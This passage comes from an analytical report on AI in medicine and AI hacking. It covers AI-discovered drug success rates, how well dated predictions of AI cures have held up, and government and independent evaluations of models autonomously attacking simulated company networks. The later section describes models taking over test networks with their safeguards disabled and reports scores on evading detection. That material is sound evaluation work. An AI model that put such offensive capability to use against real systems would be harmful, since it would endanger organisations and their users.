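Such silent discontinuations could make the success rates too high. The review *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the BCG data came from company disclosures rather than independent registries. Nobody knows how many failures are missing, but adding three in Phase 1 would lower the success rate to 21 of 27, or 78%. Adding six would lower it to 70%, the same as the FDA's figure for ordinary drugs.

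Repurposed drugs may also inflate the Phase 1 success rate for AI drugs. They often have safety data from earlier human trials, so they are likely to do well in Phase 1 whatever software suggested their new use. The same is true when an AI company licenses a molecule that another firm has already made and tested in people. Repurposed drugs made up only about 15% of AI drugs in trials by 2023, but they had dominated before 2020, so they were probably a larger share of the drugs that had finished Phase 1. If ten of BCG's 21 successes were repurposed drugs, removing them would leave 11 successes out of 14. That is still 79%, but the 95% range would widen to 52–92% and include the ordinary rate.

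AI companies also tend to choose familiar targets. *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, an earlier BCG analysis by Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, found that more than 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases or belonged to other well-known classes. Chemists have decades of experience making safe molecules for such targets. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and his colleagues think this may explain much of the Phase 1 lead, because AI programmes mostly use established biology and chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems.

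If this is right, the Phase 2 result looks worse for AI. A drug for a well-understood target should have a better-than-average chance of working in patients, as zasocitinib did, yet the pooled rate is only about average.

Comparing AI-discovered drugs with the average for all diseases may make AI look worse than it is, because about half of the AI-discovered molecules in Phases 1 and 2 were cancer drugs, which have the lowest overall approval rate of any disease area. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes this concentration to the large amount of data on kinases, many of which play a part in cancer. A fairer comparison would match each AI drug with conventional drugs for the same disease and a similar type of target, and follow both groups in public trial registries from the first patient onwards.

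### The case for better results to come

Optimists reply that these counts reflect old technology. A drug that had finished Phase 2 by the end of 2023 came from software several years older, before researchers had programs that predict the structure of a protein and drug together or design binders in a few dozen attempts. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, BCG's summary of its own study, Jayanth expects further gains in Phases 2 and 3 because companies are investing in ways to understand disease and confirm targets. The investor Robert Nelsen, whose firm Arch Venture Partners backs biotech companies, told Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once models have more data on cells and populations.

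The optimists are right that the trials provide almost no evidence about the newest methods. IQVIA's count is more recent than BCG's, but the drugs in Phase 2 over the past three years were also mostly designed with older tools. The effect of newer methods on the Phase 2 success rate will depend on what they improve. Many of them design molecules, and the table shows how little a higher Phase 1 rate alone can add. Better molecules could still help in Phase 2 when a drug fails because patients cannot tolerate an effective dose. Relay Therapeutics is trying to solve this problem with its breast cancer drug.

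Avoiding bad targets will take better data about human disease, and some people in the field doubt that such data will come soon. Primack and Rychlewski quote the journalist Derek Lowe, who says nobody knows how to clean up and categorise the existing cell data for machine learning, or whether it can be done. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor they interviewed, fears that AI in clinical development will mostly help with statistics and paperwork rather than the hard work of running large trials.

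The evidence from Phase 2 trials will improve slowly as more trials finish. Analysts would need results from about 93 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the Phase 2 success rate from 36% to 50%, and BCG's team had ten.

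## How predictions of imminent cures have turned out

Robert Nelsen's forecast that AI will disrupt the drug industry has no date, so nobody can show that it was wrong. Many predictions about AI and medicine also lack dates, but some include a year, and several of those years have passed.

### How to score a prediction

A prediction can be scored if it states a yes-or-no outcome, a date, and a source that both sides will accept to settle it. It also helps to know the base rate, which is how often the outcome happened in comparable past cases. "The FDA will approve zasocitinib by the end of June 2027" meets all these criteria. The FDA publishes its approvals, and in Sertkaya and Berger's figures it approves about 88% of the drugs it reviews.

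The base rate matters because someone who predicts approval for every drug under review will be right almost nine times in ten without knowing anything about the drugs. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting skill, helps to correct for this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives zasocitinib a 95% chance scores 0.0025 if the FDA approves it and 0.90 if it doesn't. One who repeats the base rate scores 0.014 or 0.77. A single result is weak evidence of skill, but over dozens of forecasts a real expert should have a lower average score than someone who only looks up base rates.

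Public claims about cures rarely come with a probability, and they are often worded so that they can't be scored. In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that the end of disease was "within reach", maybe within the next decade or so. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a 2026 letter to investors in which Anthropic's seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". A cure could stay within reach for fifty years without any patient receiving it. Conditions such as "if we do this right" cause a similar problem, because a speaker can blame a failed prediction on the condition unless people agreed beforehand how to check it.

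It may also be unclear what counts as a cure. According to The Argument, an online magazine, curing cancer could mean that the disease can never return, or that survivors do as well over five years as people who never had it. The magazine also recounts a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a man cured his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine developed with help from ChatGPT. In the magazine's account, ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, and the treatment extended the dog's life. This was an impressive use of a chatbot, but the result does not meet the National Cancer Institute's definition of a cure.

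### Predictions whose dates have passed

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped to develop, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

The five-year version of Hinton's prediction failed. In September 2021 Freeman and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* of software for reading mammograms. In the larger studies, 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none matched the joint decision of two or more. The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026 with more mixed results. In much of Europe, Vara's software is now allowed to report normal breast screens by itself, which is close to what Hinton described, but for only one kind of scan. Radiologists also read many other kinds,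 decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

His advice was worse than his forecast, because radiologists train for years after medical school. A country that stopped training them in 2016 would have run short in the early 2020s, when the software was not ready to replace them.

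In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it was using IBM's Watson, the system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, for its "mission to eradicate cancer". University auditors later found that the project had cost about $62 million. MD Anderson let it lapse without using the system to treat patients.

A separate product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, to recommend treatments. In one study its advice matched that of Indian specialists in 93% of breast cancer cases. This doesn't show that Watson improved care, because matching advice changes nothing for the patient, and the study doesn't show who was right in the other cases. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details of internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The system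 had learned partly from invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. The goal to "eradicate cancer" had no date, so it isn't strictly a failed forecast, but the much smaller promise that Watson would help MD Anderson's doctors treat patients did fail.

The British company Exscientia made a more careful claim in January 2020. It announced that DSP-1181, its drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, and that designing it had taken less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. The trial went ahead, so the prediction came true if one accepts the label "AI-designed". But Exscientia had predicted only that the drug would enter trials, and the developers stopped developing it after Phase 1.

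Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, also told the BBC that AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade. That deadline is still a few years away, but the result is nearly settled. IQVIA reports a median of ten years in clinical development, so a typical drug approved in 2030 will have entered human trials around 2020. BCG's team found only 75 molecules from AI-native companies that had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Most other new drugs of 2030 will therefore come from programmes that began without much AI. Unusually, medical forecasts can be checked years ahead, because trial registries list the drugs that could arrive on time.

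Hassabis made the clearest of these predictions. In January 2025 he said that Isomorphic Labs, which he founded and runs, would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. It did not, and in January 2026 the company expected its first trial by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, which it described as "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date. As of 4 December it had still not begun a human trial, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

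A one-year delay is common in drug development and doesn't show that Isomorphic's molecules are poor. But starting a first trial is one of the easiest milestones on the way to a medicine, and it depends mostly on the company's own work. If the head of a well-funded company can be wrong about that date by a year, his estimate of when all disease will end must be far less certain.

These four cases are famous partly because they went wrong, so they cannot tell us what share of medical AI predictions fail.

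### Forecasts that came true early

Some forecasts about AI in science were too cautious. Every two years since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP to test programs that predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and contestants predict those shapes. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches the measured shape.

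After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds such programs, wrote that if the recent pace continued, the problem might count as solved within two more contests, or by 2022, by which he meant an average score of about 85. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 at the next contest, in 2020. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for this work, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports.

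Mathematics is a second example. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva solved 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had predicted. Forecasts of AI's progress in hacking have also had to be revised to earlier dates.

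Both predictions had a number, a date and correct answers to check against, and a program could try again as often as its makers liked, but neither prediction was about patients. Predicting a protein's shape proved easier than many biologists had feared, but six years later it has not led to any approved drug that is widely accepted as AI-discovered. Shrivastav makes the same point in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* about Hassabis, who cites AlphaFold's predicted structures as a sign of what AI can do for medicine.

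### The claims that are still open

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that he made the timeline conditional on the emergence of "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

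In the essay, Amodei thought that cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's and probably to cure most mental illness, but he predicted only better treatment for heart disease.

Two years later, Amodei made a bolder prediction in a video that Anthropic used to begin marketing its shares on 10 November 2026. He named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". On the day the shares were listed, he made a prediction closer to the one in the essay. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, a Chinese news report, writes that he said sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could bring a century of scientific and medical progress in ten years.

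| Claim | Deadline | Condition | Speaker's financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Powerful AI must exist first | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Amodei, November 2026: four groups of diseases become "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 | None in that sentence | Anthropic was selling shares to the public |
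| Anthropic's founders, 2026: cures "within reach" | None | "Could" | The same share sale |
| Hassabis, 2025: the end of disease | About 2035 | "Maybe" | Founder and chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which has since raised $5 billion |

The investor video's deadline is consistent with the essay only if powerful AI is already here or very close, or if biology then moves at the faster end of Amodei's range. For example, if powerful AI arrived in 2029 and the work took ten years, the essay's prediction could come true in 2039, but the video's would still be wrong.

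"Relics of the past" has no agreed measure, but the essay's figure for cancer, a 95% fall, can serve as one. Amodei noted that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 18% in ten years and 87% in a century. To fall by 95% within ten years, as he predicts, they would have to drop by about 26% every year. At that rate, they would fall further in two years than the US cancer death rate did in about three decades from 1991, when it fell by a third. His deadline also covers Alzheimer's, for which doctors still have no treatment that stops the disease.

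He has a lot to gain if people believe him. According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic is aiming for up to $200 billion in annual revenue by 2028, and its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion. This does not make the prediction false, and he made a similar one in the essay two years before the sale. But a company has reason to present its most hopeful view in an investor video, and leaving out the essay's condition made the claim more attractive.

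Amodei had been more modest three months earlier. In an August post on X, quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He didn't think a marketing campaign would win back the public's trust. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he saw "early glimmers" of incredible results in biology but pledged to avoid empty promises until there were real results. The "relics" prediction is hard to reconcile with that pledge.

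### Why doctors and drug makers disagree

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, called the ten-year deadline impossible, according to Constantin. The American cardiologist Eric Topol also called it impossible, in a post included in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, a collection of reactions compiled by Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry. But Topol added that he is "very optimistic" about what AI will do for health, and The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* calls him a self-described "superfan" of Hassabis.

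Many critics begin with how long clinical trials take. MIT Technology Review gives seven years as the typical time a drug spends in human testing. At IQVIA's slower pace, a drug that entered its first trial in November 2026 would win approval just as Amodei's deadline expired, and about seven in eight such drugs never win approval. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, wrote that a drug entering trials now will reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks a realistic aim is to make advanced cancer a chronic disease, as HIV now is for many people. The length of trials is a serious problem for Amodei's deadline unless they become much shorter.

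Other critics doubt that a shortage of intelligence is holding medicine back. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, called the prediction "not likely" because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page". In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky blames the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives more than a lack of clever ideas. If she is right, cures would still have to wait for people to run experiments, even with a system as intelligent as Amodei imagines.

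Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, explained his doubts to the Financial Times in November by saying that people understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body. He said they understand code and language far better, so models can learn those more easily. The 5% is a guess, since nobody can measure how much is still unknown, and his forecasts are more useful. He expects that within ten years AI will cut the average time to develop a drug from twelve years to eight, and he hopes that the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8% to 12%.

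Those would be large gains. Out of 100 drugs entering trials, 12 would reach patients instead of 8, and they would arrive four years sooner. But 88 would still fail, and Narasimhan rejects the industry's forecasts of a cancer cure in five to ten years. His view carries extra weight because he has interests in both the drug and AI industries. He runs a drug company that works with Isomorphic, and pharmaphorum's *Novartis CEO joins board of "responsible" AI firm Anthropic* reports that he also sits on Anthropic's board.

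Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS". He said that Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to analyse some 10,000 compounds and that none had come up with a usable drug. But the test had no comparison group. By a common rule of thumb in the industry, chemists screen 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for each drug that reaches the market, so finding none among 10,000 would not be surprising, with or without AI.

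Two other executives objected to the predicted speed of progress rather than to AI itself. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca told the Wall Street Journal that it was premature to talk of AI curing cancer, and George Yancopoulos of Regeneron said AI would not turn 15 years into five. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, says the company already uses AI "for everything", from drafting documents to summarising safety reports. He hopes to double the number of promising drugs that Pfizer can successfully test in late-stage trials, but told MIT Technology Review that "this isn't solved in a day by AI".

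Drug executives have interests too, since AI companies that could discover and develop medicines by themselves would be dangerous competitors. But Pfizer and Novartis already use AI tools and would profit enormously from drugs that were developed faster and failed less often, so they have little reason to understate what those tools can do.

### The optimists' best reply

Defenders of Amodei's forecast can argue that the past failures involved much weaker software. Watson was a question-answering system built around 2011, and Exscientia designed DSP-1181 before 2020. Amodei's essay is about machines that can do most of what a leading scientist does, including proposing experiments and directing the people who run them. If such machines arrive, the record of earlier programs will be a poor guide.

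Amodei also argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that researchers could often have made them much earlier. Biologists found CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. A million tireless researchers who had read everything might shorten many such gaps at once. The protein-folding and mathematics forecasts give this argument some support, because they show that people can badly underestimate progress once a new method starts to work. Even Narasimhan accepts that regulators might relax trial requirements if researchers could show that they can confidently predict how a drug will behave in the body.

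This is a good argument that medicine could speed up a great deal, but a weaker one for any particular year. CRISPR also shows how long the later steps take. After the initial discovery, 25 years passed before anybody saw its use. Scientists had a working gene-editing tool in 2012, and the first treatment based on it, for sickle cell disease, won approval eleven years later, in late 2023.

The reply also has to be falsifiable. If every disappointment can be explained by saying the AI was not yet powerful enough, the forecast is no more testable than a prediction that a cure is "within reach". Amodei could fix this by naming a test for powerful AI, so that everyone would know when his five to ten years had begun.

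### What ordinary success rates predict

Critics who say "impossible" are also making a forecast, with a probability of zero, and they will deserve a bad score if they are wrong. For individual drugs, historical success rates give more useful probabilities:

| Event | When the result is due | Chance at historical rates |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves zasocitinib | Early 2027 | 88% |
| Rentosertib passes Phase 3 and wins approval | Trial results expected in October 2029 | 58% if it counts as an ordinary Phase 3 drug, 21% if it counts as a Phase 2 drug |
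| The 117 AI-enabled medicines counted in 2026 lead to approvals | Mostly over the next decade | About 15 approvals in total |

Zasocitinib's chance of approval is probably better than 88%, because its Phase 3 results were clear. But its claim to be the first AI-discovered drug approved in the United States would be disputed, because people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. For rentosertib, the lower figure may be more accurate, because Insilico skipped the trial that normally confirms a benefit before Phase 3. The rates are also based on US drug development, while the evidence for rentosertib so far comes from China.

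The estimate of 15 approvals comes from multiplying 117 by the usual one-in-eight chance. With BCG's higher success rates for Phases 1 and 2, it rises to about 23. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so even the higher estimate, spread over many diseases, is less than half a normal year's approvals. Past success rates don't account for a sudden change in methods, and later candidates could do much better. But even if development took six years instead of ten, treatments able to make cancer a relic by November 2036 would need to be in human trials by late 2030.

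## Controlled tests of AI hacking ability

The people who measure AI's hacking ability kept raising their estimates in 2026, whereas many predictions of cures have missed their dates. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models since 2023. AISI doesn't sell models, and it has tested models from several companies in the same way. Some of its tests are short, self-contained tasks, which belong on the benchmark rung of the ladder of evidence. Others are cyber ranges, which belong on the rung above.

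### Measuring ability by the length of a task

In the short tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A percentage score is hard to interpret because it depends on the tasks' difficulty, so AISI also estimates a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

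To calculate it, AISI assigns each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Models then attempt the tasks, and researchers fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen to define it. Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks (odds of one to one), and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. Its odds are then two to one (67%) for 30-minute tasks and four to one (80%) for 15-minute tasks. Its time horizon is therefore an hour at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%.

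AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would succeed four times out of five at tasks like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model may need more or less time than the expert.

AISI assumes that the horizon of the best models grows exponentially:

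H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months elapsed, and d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of 8 months, a year contains 1.5 doublings, so a 16-minute horizon grows to about 45 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a year contains about 2.6 doublings, so the same horizon grows to 94 minutes. After two years, the two forecasts are about 2 hours and 9 hours.

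In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

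Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate, based on five benchmarks, that put the doubling time at about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures time horizons for software engineering, a broader but related skill. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's data.

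| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | – |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | – |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours |
| AISI, from METR's software data | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 | – |

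The estimates of the horizon itself agree much less well. If the horizon had grown from 6 minutes in mid-2025 to 3 hours in February 2026, when the best models in the Lyptus study came out, it would have doubled about every two months, far faster than either study found. These estimates evidently depend on which tasks researchers choose and how many attempts and how much computing they allow. A doubling time from one consistent set of tests is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of horizons from different studies.

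AISI's own estimate has several weaknesses. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Different experts might have been faster or slower. The trend is based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one model released before Mythos Preview only moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. This understates what models can do, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and finds that performance would probably improve further with more. Even so, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure how much harder a task must be before these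 models start to fail.

AISI's May update appears to be its latest published estimate of the doubling time. Several stronger models have come out since then, and AISI needed harder tests to measure what they can do.

### Two weakly defended networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

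AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level short tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

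Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computing, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between the two models on The Last Ones. The 95% Wilson intervals for their underlying success rates run from about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and from 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate, and a single complete run shows that a model can link all the steps.

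However, both networks were easy targets. AISI had built in vulnerabilities that formed a route through them, and nobody was defending them. Models started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access.

### Zero Energy

AISI wanted its next range to stay difficult for some time. The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route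 for attackers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out in July 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

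These results are much more consistent than those on the earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would solve it at least about three quarters of the time. The models also treated the network as a research problem, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed and tested their own hypotheses and built tools instead of only applying known methods.

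AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Some reports compare the five hours the model took to break into the network with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing it, but these are different tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points this out and also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The gap between Sol and the Astra models may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

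### The limits of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. This makes sense in a test of ability, because the results would otherwise partly reflect the safeguards. But it means ordinary customers could not expect the same performance. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI says it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access for security work.

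A bigger limitation is that the network had automated security controls but no security team. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder during a typical 15-hour run and cut off its access. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection, stay inside a network or do real damage.

Another evaluator's results suggest that AI models are weaker at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for three kinds of short challenge. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. In evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all its completed runs and Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved on the evasion score.

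Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result on a network it also describes as hardened, because the word covers a wide range of defences and the two organisations tested the model on different systems. Both consider the model dangerous. Irregular concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets.

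The Zero Energy test also had a set-up error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In effect, they started as an attacker who already had a foothold, so the runs are poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, where models also started with access to the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

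Other differences from a real company could have made the task easier or harder. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer weak points to exploit. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed in this test.

OpenAI had already given both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". A model qualifies for this rating if it meets either of two criteria. The first is the ability to find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the rating, particularly on the second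 criterion.

The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, urges organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the NCSC's reading of the test in more detail. The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today. It also warns that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date, and it wants organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

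This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, so a model can be dangerous without defeating the best defences. It is still unknown how often such attacks would succeed, because that depends on how quickly people notice them and respond.

### Whether the claims about Mythos were exaggerated

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. It set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early access so that they could repair their systems. Before Zero Energy, sceptics questioned whether AI's hacking ability had really jumped and suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

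Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on the AI model Mythos in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It judged the model's ability to find vulnerabilities separately from its ability to develop exploits for them.

For exploit development, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had designed one of them itself, but they also included AISI's ranges.

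Epoch gave two explanations for why the models had looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing's members received a much stronger version. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, so those benchmarks could hardly distinguish them. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way, since GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months and was the weaker of the two at developing exploits.

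The sceptics had a better case on finding vulnerabilities. The start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries, though recognising a published flaw may be easier than finding it first. In curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Members of Project Glasswing did find many more flaws in their software after April, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

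Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The model was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but the evidence did not show how much better it was at finding vulnerabilities on the same budget. Its advantage there was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can still matter in practice, because people have to check what a model reports.

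Epoch extended this conclusion to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same week. On a test by Irregular in which models must complete an attack from start to finish, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. These scores are consistent with both Mythos models being much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, their contemporary, and Mythos 5 being modestly better than Mythos Preview.

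The benchmarks that Epoch relied on have quickly become outdated. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In June, Epoch said the benchmark could still show large differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 100% by September.

A perfect score can overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may have been harder, or the model may have been trained on public documents that describe older flaws and sometimes working exploits for them.

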